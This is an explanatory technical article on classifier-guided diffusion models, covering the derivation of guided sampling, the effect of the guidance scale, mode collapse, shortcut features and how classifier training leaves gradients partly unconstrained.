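# Do classifier-guided generative models produce the classifier's concept of a class or the human one?

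## What is a classifier-guided generative model?

A classifier-guided generative model combines two neural networks, a generator and a classifier. The generator produces new images (or molecules, or stretches of DNA) that resemble its training data. The classifier scores the generator's unfinished outputs for how well they fit a chosen label, and the sampling procedure uses those scores to push the outputs towards that label.

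The standard example comes from Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They trained a generator on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without giving it the labels. On its own, it might produce a picture of anything in ImageNet, such as a teapot, a school bus or a beetle. To get pictures of Pembroke Welsh corgis, they trained a separate classifier on the labels. At every step between random noise and finished picture, they computed which small change to the unfinished picture would most raise the classifier's probability for "Pembroke Welsh corgi", and shifted the picture in that direction before the generator continued. When the shifts were large enough, the finished pictures looked to them like corgis.

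Classifier guidance steers a generator during sampling with the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class, such as "corgi". The gradient points in the direction in which that log-probability increases fastest. The guidance scale multiplies the gradient, so a larger scale steers the generator more strongly. This steering optimises the classifier's score, which does not guarantee that anyone else would call the result a corgi.

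### The two networks

A classifier takes an image and assigns a probability to each label on a list that its designers fixed before training. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and their probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the network on labelled photographs so that it gives the correct label a higher probability.

The list has no entry for "none of these", so even a square of grey static gets 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, and one of them can be large. A probability of 0.9 for "corgi" means only that the corgi label scored higher than the other 999, and the image may not show a corgi. The fixed list also limits what guidance can aim at. Lu (2026) points out in a textbook on generative models that a finite set of labels cannot cover every concept a user might want.

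A generative model learns from a set of examples how to produce new ones that could plausibly have come from the same set. The distribution it samples from without guidance is its prior.

Diffusion models, the generators in most of this literature, learn to make images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a random amount of noise into a photograph, and the network predicts that noise. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate and usually adds a little new noise. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 such steps for most of their ImageNet results. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the image's broad structure as forming first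 and its detail later.

The classifier has to guide generation from the start, when the draft is still mostly noise, but an ordinary classifier has been trained only on clean photographs. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) warns that an off-the-shelf classifier makes more errors on noisy samples, which makes guidance erratic. Dhariwal and Nichol avoided this by training their classifier on images with the same noise that the generator handles. Such a network is called a noise-aware classifier. Some papers call it "robust", though that word more often describes classifiers trained to resist inputs deliberately altered to fool them.

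### Three probabilities and Bayes' rule

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for a label. Three quantities are easy to run together:

- $p(x)$ is how common an image is in the data, whatever it shows. The generator approximates this.
- $p(y\mid x)$ is how likely the label is, given the image. The classifier approximates this.
- $p(x\mid y)$ is how common the image is among images with that label. Drawing from this distribution gives pictures of corgis in their ordinary variety.

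The quantities $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ can rank images differently. A studio portrait of a corgi on a white background may have $p(y\mid x)$ close to 1 but a small $p(x\mid y)$, because few photographs of corgis look like that. A photograph of a corgi half hidden behind a sofa is more typical, so its $p(x\mid y)$ is higher, but it is harder to label with confidence, so its $p(y\mid x)$ is lower.

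Bayes' rule connects the three:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator is the overall frequency of the label, which is the same for every image, so it only rescales the answer. The rule therefore starts with the images the generator would produce anyway and reweights each one by the probability that it is a corgi. The generator doesn't need to be trained specifically on corgis. For a diffusion model, the same rule holds at every noise level, with $x$ replaced by the noisy draft, so the classifier can steer from the first step.

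Classifier guidance is exact only when the probabilities it uses are the true ones. Lai and colleagues note that, at a guidance scale of 1, the true $p(y\mid x)$ gives the true distribution of the class, but a trained classifier provides only a surrogate for $p(y\mid x)$. They add that the classifier may not fit the distribution the generator has learned, because it is trained separately.

A small error in the classifier can cause a large error in the samples. Suppose 1% of the generator's pictures show corgis and 10% show empty lawns. The classifier correctly assigns "corgi" a probability of 1 for every corgi picture and 0 for everything else, except that it wrongly assigns 0.1 to empty lawns, perhaps because many corgis in its training data stood on grass. Under Bayes' rule, the corgis get a weight of $0.01\times 1=0.01$ and the lawns a weight of $0.10\times 0.1=0.01$, so half of the "corgi"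 samples are empty lawns. Yet this classifier has perfect accuracy on a yes-or-no test, because 0.1 is below the 0.5 needed for a "yes".

Diffusion models add a further difficulty because guidance uses the gradient of the classifier's log-probability rather than the probability itself. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) construct classifiers whose probabilities get arbitrarily close to the true ones on average while their gradients stay wrong or get worse without limit. They also prove that this cannot happen if the classifier meets a precise smoothness condition.

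In these theorems, the true $p(y\mid x)$ is how often an image like $x$ carries the label $y$ in the labelled data. A perfect classifier would therefore reproduce any odd habits of the people who labelled the data. Even flawless guidance produces corgis as the dataset defines them, so the images match an ordinary viewer's idea of a corgi only to the extent that the labels do.

### Two concepts of a corgi

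Comparing a classifier's concept of a corgi with the human one requires a measurable definition of each. The classifier's concept of a class is the set of images to which it assigns a high probability for that class. The human concept is the set of images that people, given no hint, label as that class. "Concept" here means only a set of images and doesn't imply that the classifier understands anything about dogs.

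It is easy to check whether a sample fits the classifier's concept by running the classifier and comparing its output with a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.9. To check the human concept, researchers can show people the guided samples without the label, ask what each picture shows, and count how often they name the class. The label must be withheld because somebody who hears "corgi" first will find ears and a snout in a fairly shapeless orange blob.

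The count also needs a baseline from real photographs. Many people will call a clear photograph of a corgi "a dog", and even fewer people can tell a Pembroke corgi from a Cardigan, which ImageNet lists as a separate class, than can name a corgi. If people name real photographs correctly 70% of the time, the generated images should be compared with that 70%. The experimenter should also decide beforehand whether to accept "dog" as a correct answer.

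Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment offers indirect evidence on this question. At a guidance scale of 1, their classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, yet the samples did not match those classes "upon visual inspection". At a larger scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the problem went away; their corgis at scale 10 look far more like corgis than those at scale 1. The discrepancy at scale 1 is real, because about half of the samples should have matched if the probabilities had been accurate. But a probability of 50% does not place a sample clearly inside the classifier's concept. Dhariwal and Nichol also apparently inspected the samples themselves, knowing which class they had asked for, rather than having people name the class without being told it. The result at scale 10 has the same weakness.

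A naming test also differs from asking people what they like. Lai and colleagues use "control" for meeting the condition and "alignment" for meeting human preferences once the condition is met. A viewer can recognise a corgi in a picture they dislike. The naming test measures control, with people judging whether the picture meets the condition.

### Three kinds of failure

Guided samples can go wrong in ways that call for different evidence and probably different remedies.

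The classifier may assign a high probability for the target class to a sample that people cannot recognise, seeing only texture, noise or a smear of fur-coloured patches. In the extreme case, the sample is close to an adversarial example, an input changed so that a classifier gives an answer people would not give.

People may also recognise the picture easily, but as something other than the intended class. The empty lawns above, for example, are clearly lawns, and nobody would label them "corgi". A generator with a strong prior can make this failure hard to notice, because each image on its own looks like a competent photograph.

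The remaining failure can't be seen in any single picture. Every sample is a recognisable corgi, but all of them face the camera on a sunny day, and none are asleep, wet or seen from behind. This generator would still get a perfect score on a naming test. To detect the loss, we have to compare the whole set of samples with the whole set of real images. One measure that does this is recall, the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. (Its counterpart, precision, is the share of generated images that fall among real ones.) Dhariwal and Nichol give an example of narrow coverage when they compare their model with BigGAN-deep, an earlier image generator of a different type. Their model's samples included a tench, a freshwater fish, without a person holding it, while BigGAN-deep's did not.

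Papers in this literature commonly report two summary scores. The Inception Score (IS) is higher when a fixed classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are spread over many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between real and generated images in the feature space of a fixed classifier, and lower is better. Both scores depend on a classifier, so neither can replace human judgments. FID can also improve while coverage, measured by recall, falls. When Dhariwal and Nichol added guidance at scale 10 to a generator that already used class labels, FID improved from 10.9 to 9.1 but recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32.

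### Where guidance came from and where it survives

Dhariwal and Nichol credit two earlier groups with showing that a classifier's gradients can condition a diffusion model after its training. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues did this in 2015, when they introduced diffusion models, and Yang Song and colleagues did it in 2020, when they used a classifier to generate chosen classes of the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 paper applied guidance to the larger ImageNet dataset and made its strength adjustable. On 256×256 images, their guided model reached an FID of 4.59, better than BigGAN-deep's 6.95, and the technique became widely known.

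Classifier guidance dominated image generation only briefly. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans soon proposed classifier-free guidance, which replaces the separate classifier with the difference between a generator's own predictions with and without the class label. Lu lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion as well-known systems that adopted it. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that most text-to-image systems relied on it by then, and that diffusion models that generate text had adopted it too.

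Separate classifiers are still used when the condition is chosen after the generator has been trained. Classifier-free guidance needs a generator trained with the condition as an input, so it cannot handle an arbitrary new condition without retraining, as *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) notes. Sahu and colleagues add that training a new classifier takes far fewer resources than training a new generator.

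This is the normal situation in biology and chemistry, where one laboratory may want a stable protein and another a soluble one. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers pretrained generators of DNA, proteins and molecules with off-the-shelf scoring functions, partly because training a noise-aware classifier for each new target is inconvenient. *APCyc* (2026), a method for designing ring-shaped peptides as possible drugs, combines gradients from several learned predictors of physical and chemical properties. These predictors output a quantity rather than a class label, but they guide the generator as a classifier would.

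Guidance has a different use in medical imaging. *MedDiME* (2026) uses a classifier to guide the generation of medical counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to show what would change the classifier's answer. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a family of such methods for images in general, and says that a user should ideally be able to inspect which concepts drove the classifier's answer. Here the user wants to see the classifier's concept. If the altered scan shows a change that no radiologist would associate with the disease, the method may still have worked as intended and exposed a fault in the classifier.

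## What does guidance do to the samples, step by step?

At every sampling step, classifier guidance moves the centre of the distribution from which the sampler draws the next draft. The direction and size of the move depend on both the generator and the classifier, so guided samples are not simply the images with the highest classifier scores.

### One guided step

Dhariwal and Nichol set the procedure out as their Algorithm 1. It starts from a draft $x_T$ of pure Gaussian noise and repeats three operations for $t=T, T-1,\dots,1$:

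1. The generator takes the current draft $x_t$ and proposes a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the next one. The mean is a slightly cleaner version of the draft. The covariance sets how far the next draft may stray from that mean.
2. The classifier takes the same draft and computes $\log p(y\mid x_t)$ for the wanted label $y$. Its gradient $g=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$ has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that value increases.
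3. The sampler draws the next draft $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu+s\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$, where $s$ is the guidance scale.

With $s=0$, this is ordinary unguided sampling. With $s>0$, the randomness in each step stays the same and only the centre moves.

The factor $\Sigma$ in the shift comes from applying Bayes' rule to a single step. The ideal guided step would draw from

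$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)=Z\,p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,p(y\mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. Nobody can usually draw from this distribution exactly, because $p(y\mid x_{t-1})$ is a neural network with no simple formula. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore use a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the classifier's log-probability with a straight line through its value at $\mu$:

$$\log p(y\mid x_{t-1})\approx \log p(y\mid \mu)+(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g.$$

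The generator's proposal is Gaussian, so its log-density is $-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu)$ plus a constant. Adding the two and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)+\tfrac12 g^\top\Sigma g+\text{constant}.$$

The term $\tfrac12 g^\top\Sigma g$ does not depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it only rescales the density. What remains is a Gaussian with the old covariance and the new mean $\mu+\Sigma g$. Multiplying $g$ by $s$ gives the algorithm. (The derivation takes the gradient at $\mu$, while the algorithm as printed takes it at $x_t$. The two points are close when the steps are small.)

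The derivation assumes that the classifier's log-probability has low curvature compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$ over the range where the next draft is likely to fall. Dhariwal and Nichol justify this by taking the limit of infinitely many steps, where $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. A real sampler takes a finite number of steps, so treating the log-probability as a straight line is an approximation. A large scale $s$ makes the approximation worse because it multiplies the curvature as well as the slope.

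The derivation also depends on the random draw in the third operation, so it doesn't cover deterministic samplers such as DDIM, which Dhariwal and Nichol use when they want fewer than 50 steps. For those, they instead subtract a multiple of the classifier's gradient from the generator's noise estimate. This works because the noise estimate is, up to a known factor, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images (the "score"), and the score of a product is the sum of its factors' scores.

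### What a larger scale aims at

Multiplying the gradient of a logarithm by $s$ is the same as raising the quantity inside the logarithm to the power $s$:

$$s\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)^s.$$

Scaled guidance therefore aims at the distribution

$$p_s(x)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s.$$

At $s=0$ this is the generator's prior, and at $s=1$ it is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Above 1, the exponent widens the gap in weight between images the classifier labels confidently and those it labels less confidently. Suppose the classifier gives a studio portrait of a corgi a probability of 0.99 and a corgi half hidden by a sofa a probability of 0.5. At $s=1$, the portrait gets about twice the weight of the sofa picture. At $s=10$, it gets $(0.99/0.5)^{10}\approx 930$ times the weight, so the sofa picture almost disappears from the target even though it also shows a corgi.

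A larger exponent can also remove the classifier's mistakes from the samples, but only if the classifier was unsure about them. In the earlier example, the classifier gave empty lawns a probability of 0.1, and half of the samples at $s=1$ were lawns. At $s=2$ the lawns' share falls to about 9%, and at $s=10$ it is negligible. But if the classifier had given the lawns 0.99, they would make up about 91% of the samples at $s=1$ and still about 90% at $s=10$.

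Dhariwal and Nichol's results fit this account, though they don't prove it. For a generator trained without labels on 256×256 ImageNet pictures, FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10. If the generator, classifier and sampler had all been exact, scale 1 would have reproduced the real class distributions, so guidance could not have made FID worse. Some error in the classifier, its gradients or the sampling must have caused the increase, and a scale of 10 compensated for much of that error.

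Guidance scales from different experiments are not always comparable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that a generator trained with labels already approximates $p(x\mid y)$, which contains one factor of $p(y\mid x)$, so guiding it at scale $w$ should match guiding a generator trained without labels at scale $w+1$. This equivalence holds only in theory. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a generator that already used labels.

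Ho and Salimans also plot the target distribution for three classes in two dimensions, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud. As the scale grows, each cloud loses its round shape, moves away from the other two and contracts into the region where the classifier is most confident. The classifier here makes no mistakes, so the drift away from typical members of the class comes from the exponent alone.

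Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, write that a scale other than 1 does not in general correspond to a valid probability density. They credit the proof to Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*. The proof concerns Dhariwal and Nichol's remark that scaling is equivalent to using a "re-normalized classifier distribution", $p(y\mid x)^s/Z$ with a constant $Z$. For that to be a distribution over labels, each image's probabilities must add up to 1 after they are raised to the power $s$ and divided by $Z$. With two labels and $s=2$, an image with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 needs $Z=0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, while an image with 0.9 and 0.1 needs $Z=0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so no constant works for both. Chao and colleagues show that normalising properly requires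 a $Z(x)$ that changes with the image. The gradient then has an extra term, $-\nabla_x\log Z(x)$, which Algorithm 1 leaves out.

This is a good reason not to call the scaled classifier a classifier, but it doesn't invalidate the target over images. With a finite list of labels, $p(y\mid x)^s$ never exceeds 1, so $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ has a finite total over all images, and dividing by that total gives a proper density. Kawar and colleagues' summary is broader than the proof supports.

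### Why the samples miss the target

A more damaging problem is that Algorithm 1 does not generally sample from $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ when $s$ differs from 1, even with perfect networks and infinitely many steps. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace this observation to 2023 work by Yilun Du and colleagues. The algorithm misses this target because the classifier scores noisy intermediate images, while the target is defined over finished ones.

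A noisy draft could become many different finished pictures $x_0$, and a perfect noise-aware classifier gives it the average of $p(y\mid x_0)$ over them. Scaled guidance raises this average to the power $s$, but sampling from the target would require raising $p(y\mid x_0)$ to the power $s$ for each picture before averaging.

A draft might be equally likely to become an image that the classifier gives a corgi probability of 1 or one that it gives a probability of 0. At $s=10$, the draft's weight under the target should be $(1^{10}+0^{10})/2=0.5$, but guidance uses $0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$, which is about 500 times too small. Guidance therefore pushes undecided drafts much too hard towards regions where the class is already clear.

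*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves what this leads to in a simple case, where two classes never overlap and every finished image has a probability of either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the target is the same at every scale above zero, but the samples still change. When the classes occupy two separate intervals on a line and the scale is large, almost all the samples from a deterministic sampler land near the end of the wanted interval that is farthest from the other class. Their classifier probability is no higher there, because it is already 1 throughout the interval. If the interval stood for corgis, guidance would produce the corgis least like the other class rather than typical ones.

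Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why very large guidance scales distort pictures. In their example, the guided draft first overshoots the edge of the data and then returns. The generator had few training examples out there, so its predictions are least reliable where the draft needs them to get back. They prove that for any non-zero level of error in the generator, there are cases where a large enough scale leaves nearly all the samples outside the data.

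The outcome depends on the sampler too. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out a one-dimensional case exactly. The label $c$ is a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the data point is $c$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and the sampler asks for $c=0$. They study classifier-free guidance, but with exact networks the classifier's gradient gives the same update. The target variance is $2/(s+1)$. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives $(2-2^{2-2s})/(2s-1)$, and a deterministic one gives $2^{1-s}$. For a few scales, the variances are:

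| Guidance scale $s$ | Target | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

All three agree at $s=1$. At $s=10$, the deterministic sampler has about 1% of the intended variance. So the scale alone does not determine the distribution, and in this example guidance narrows the samples more than the formula $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ predicts.

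Bradley and Nakkiran describe the noisy sampler more accurately. In the limit of small steps, each guided step is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the class followed by a small random move towards a sharpened distribution at the current noise level. That distribution has an exponent of $2s-1$, so a scale of $s = 10$ gives an exponent of 19.

Guidance still raises the classifier's score in a specific sense. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance lowers the average of $1/p(y\mid x)$ over the samples, without assuming that the data are Gaussian. A sample with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 in this average, while one with 0.9 counts as about 1.1. The guarantee is therefore mostly about reducing the number of samples that the classifier would score very low, and it allows individual samples to score lower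 than they would without guidance.

The samples that remain depend heavily on the classifier. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports experiments on one-dimensional data with narrow clusters at −1 and +1. Guidance pushed the drafts away from the classifier's decision boundary near zero, more strongly at larger scales. Different classifiers produced entirely different paths. With a linear classifier at scale 1, a noticeable share of samples ended up in the wrong cluster.

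### What the generator's prior holds back

The classifier's gradient can also be used without a generator. Repeatedly adding a small multiple of $g$ to any image, and recomputing $g$ each time, is gradient ascent on the classifier's score, a standard way of making adversarial examples. When Kawar and colleagues did this to photographs, an ordinary classifier's gradients added more adversarial noise and less content resembling the target class than the gradients of a classifier trained to resist such noise.

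Classifier guidance follows the same kind of gradient. Ho and Salimans say that guidance can be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient". Yet Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples. The generator's prior may explain why, and a small example can make this explanation exact.

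Suppose three independent features describe each picture: the animal's shape, the background, and a pixel pattern too faint for anyone to notice. In the generator's unguided pictures, each feature follows a Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape, 1 for background and 0.01 for the pixel pattern. The classifier's log-probability for "corgi" is locally linear in these features, with a slope of 1 for shape, 0.5 for background and 5 for the pixel pattern.

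The steep gradient on the pixel pattern is realistic because even a small ripple in the classifier's output can have a steep slope. A ripple with a height of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches about 63. Sahu and colleagues use such high-frequency ripples to build the misleading classifiers described earlier.

For a Gaussian prior and a linear log-probability, the target $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ is again a Gaussian, and the algebra of the single step gives its mean as $\mu+s\Sigma g$. Each feature therefore shifts by $s$ times its variance times its gradient. At $s=10$:

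| Feature | Standard deviation | Gradient | Guided shift | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Background | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pixel pattern | 0.01 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Plain gradient ascent moves each feature in proportion to its gradient alone, so it would move the pixel pattern five times as far as the shape. When the shape had moved one standard deviation, the pattern would have moved 500 of its own. Guidance moves the pattern half a standard deviation, which is well within the range the generator produces without guidance.

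The prior doesn't hold back the background in this way, because the background varies as much as the shape does in ordinary pictures. Guidance moves it half as far as the shape. If the classifier has learned to treat grass as evidence of a corgi, the background is a shortcut feature: it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what people mean by "corgi". The prior suppresses features that hardly ever vary, but it doesn't distinguish which of the remaining features people count as part of the class. Raising the scale $s$ doesn't help either, because the background still shifts half as far as the shape at every value of $s$.

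In this example $\Sigma$ describes the variation across whole pictures, but in Algorithm 1 it describes a single step. Dhariwal and Nichol's generator keeps the variance of each pixel value in a step between two limits that are the same for all pixels, so one step treats a faint pattern and a large shape almost alike. The protection builds up over the run. While the draft is noisy, the noise swamps the faint pattern, and an accurate noise-aware classifier has only a tiny gradient there. If the classifier pushes the pattern too far, the generator tends to remove the excess in later steps, since it has learned that the pattern barely varies. This correction depends on the quality of the generator, and if the push comes near the end of the run, few steps remain to correct it.

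The shifts of 10 and 5 standard deviations are too large to take literally, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero and so cannot keep rising linearly. The classifier's gradient shrinks as it becomes more confident. For a simple two-class classifier, the gradient is proportional to $1-p(y\mid x)$, so it is 50 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5.

We can redo the example with such a classifier. Let the log-odds of "corgi", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, be linear in the three features, and let the average unguided picture have a probability of 0.5 and the same gradients as before. At $s=10$, the target then peaks about 1.1 standard deviations from the average picture in shape, 0.56 in background and 0.06 in the pixel pattern. The classifier's probability at that peak is about 0.94. Actual guided drafts may go further, because the classifier's probability takes longer to approach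 1 on a noisy draft than it would on a clean picture. Saturation shortens all three shifts by the same factor, so the background still moves half as far as the shape.

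## How does a classifier's idea of a class differ from a person's?

The classifier in the last example treated grass as evidence of a corgi, so guidance changed the background. Ordinary training does little to discourage a classifier from using such cues. It rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a high probability on labelled photographs, and any cue that predicts the label helps with that.

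### What training rewards

An ImageNet classifier only has to tell corgis apart from the other 999 classes. If no other class combined orange fur with a white chest, a network could do well on corgis by detecting those two colours together, without learning that corgis have four legs. People would notice if a generated corgi had no legs, but this classifier would still give it a high probability of being a corgi.

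*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes a simpler case. If the horse photographs in a dataset carry a watermark, a classifier can label them correctly by detecting the watermark, a shortcut feature, and ignoring the horse. Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the watermark predicts the label there too. But the classifier's concept leaves out horses without a watermark and includes watermarked pictures of other things. A generator that learned from the same photographs can easily produce watermarks, so its prior won't stop guidance from adding them.

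For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is zero when the classifier gives the label a probability of 1. Kawar and colleagues point out that this loss pushes the classifier towards 1 for the given label and 0 for all the others on every photograph, so its outputs need not match how likely the label really is. If a photograph of a corgi half hidden behind a sofa is labelled "corgi", the target probability is 1, even if half of viewers would hesitate. With unlimited data, similar pictures would appear with different labels, and the true probabilities would give the lowest loss. But a real dataset rarely contains two nearly identical photographs, so a large network can fit each label separately.

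The loss also depends only on the classifier's probabilities for the training images, not on the gradients that guidance uses. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for those images but have very different gradients.

### A proof that does not reach guidance

Kawar and colleagues make a stronger claim, that training leaves a classifier's gradients completely free. They take it from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The proof is short. A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $h_1,\dots,h_C$ into probabilities:

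$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{h_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}.$$

Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{h_y(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{h_y(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}=p(y\mid x).$$

The probabilities stay the same for every image, and so do the loss and the accuracy, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, where $g$ can be any smooth function. Kawar and colleagues adapt this proof in Appendix B of their paper and extend it to classifiers trained on noisy images, such as Dhariwal and Nichol's. They conclude that training is "oblivious to arbitrary changes in model gradients".

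This is true of the logits' gradients, but classifier guidance uses the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, which is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla h_y-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla h_j.$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to both the first term and the sum, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two changes cancel. Suppose a classifier gives "corgi" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each, and their logits have slopes of 3 and 1 with respect to some pixel. Guidance toward "corgi" uses a slope of $3-(0.5\times 3+0.5\times 1)=1$. If $g$ has a slope of 100, the logits' slopes become 103 and 101, and guidance still uses $103-(0.5\times 103+0.5\times 101)=1$. The same result follows more quickly from the fact that adding $g$ doesn't change the probabilities for any image, so it can't change their gradients.

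Srinivas and Fleuret note in their original statement that adding $g$ doesn't change the gradient of the loss. Since the loss is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, its gradient is the guidance gradient with the sign reversed. The version in Kawar and colleagues' appendix omits this point, which also weakens one of their reasons for preferring adversarially robust classifiers. They argue that adversarial training would detect the added $g$, because the altered training images depend on the classifier's gradients. But the attack that produces those images follows the gradient of the loss, so $g$ doesn't change the images either. Their experimental evidence for robust classifiers doesn't depend on this argument.

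Lerma and Lucas show the difference between the two gradients in a real network. They modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by adding the same quantity to every logit. This quantity was ten times the total activation in the upper-left corner of the network's last pooling layer. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect a chosen score. The heatmap computed from the logits moved to the upper-left corner for both the soccer ball and the maze, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities stayed where it had been.

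The logits contain something that guidance doesn't need. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$h_y(x)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as log-densities, up to a constant, of a generative model implicit in the classifier. The last term is then the classifier's estimate of $\log p(x)$, or how common an image is. Adding $g$ changes only this estimate, which classifier guidance doesn't use because the generator supplies $p(x)$.

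### Gradients that training does leave free

Other constructions do change the gradient that guidance uses. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple to the loss itself, much like the ripples from Sahu and colleagues described earlier. They also point out that random errors left over from training can easily dominate the gradient where the classifier is confident, because the gradient is close to zero there. Guidance tends to push drafts towards these confident regions.

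Sahu and colleagues bound the error in a classifier's guidance gradient under a smoothness condition. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's, a measure of how much they differ that falls as the expected cross-entropy falls. If the classifier is smooth enough, the mean squared error of its guidance gradient is at most of order $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Making this bound ten times smaller requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 dimensions, so the bound can allow a large error even for a good classifier. Sahu and colleagues also construct a case that reaches this rate, so no better rate holds in general without further assumptions.

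The number of dimensions also matters because realistic photographs probably lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, most of which look like static. Training on photographs determines the classifier's behaviour along this surface but barely constrains it in directions that lead off the surface. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier there is another that gives identical outputs on the whole surface but has almost any chosen gradient. If the surface has $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, the gradient can match the chosen target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once both are suitably rescaled.

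In their example, a bank's classifier decides on loans using gender, with a weight of 0.9, and income, with a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times their income, and changes the weights to 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. For a real applicant with income $I$, income and tax together contribute $400.1I-1{,}000\times 0.4I=0.1I$, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient now points almost entirely towards higher income and lower tax, a combination no real applicant has. Anders and colleagues take their gradients before the final conversion to probabilities, but the new weights also affect the gradient of the log-probability, whereas the added $g$ cancels. In a two-class model, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient before conversion multiplied by $1-p$.

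These are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training might not produce anything so extreme. Training on noisy images should also reduce the classifier's freedom, because noise moves the images off the surface in every direction. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore trains on examples from a wide region around each photograph. That region shrinks as the noise fades, so the problem should be greatest near the end of sampling, or with an off-the-shelf classifier trained only on clean photographs.

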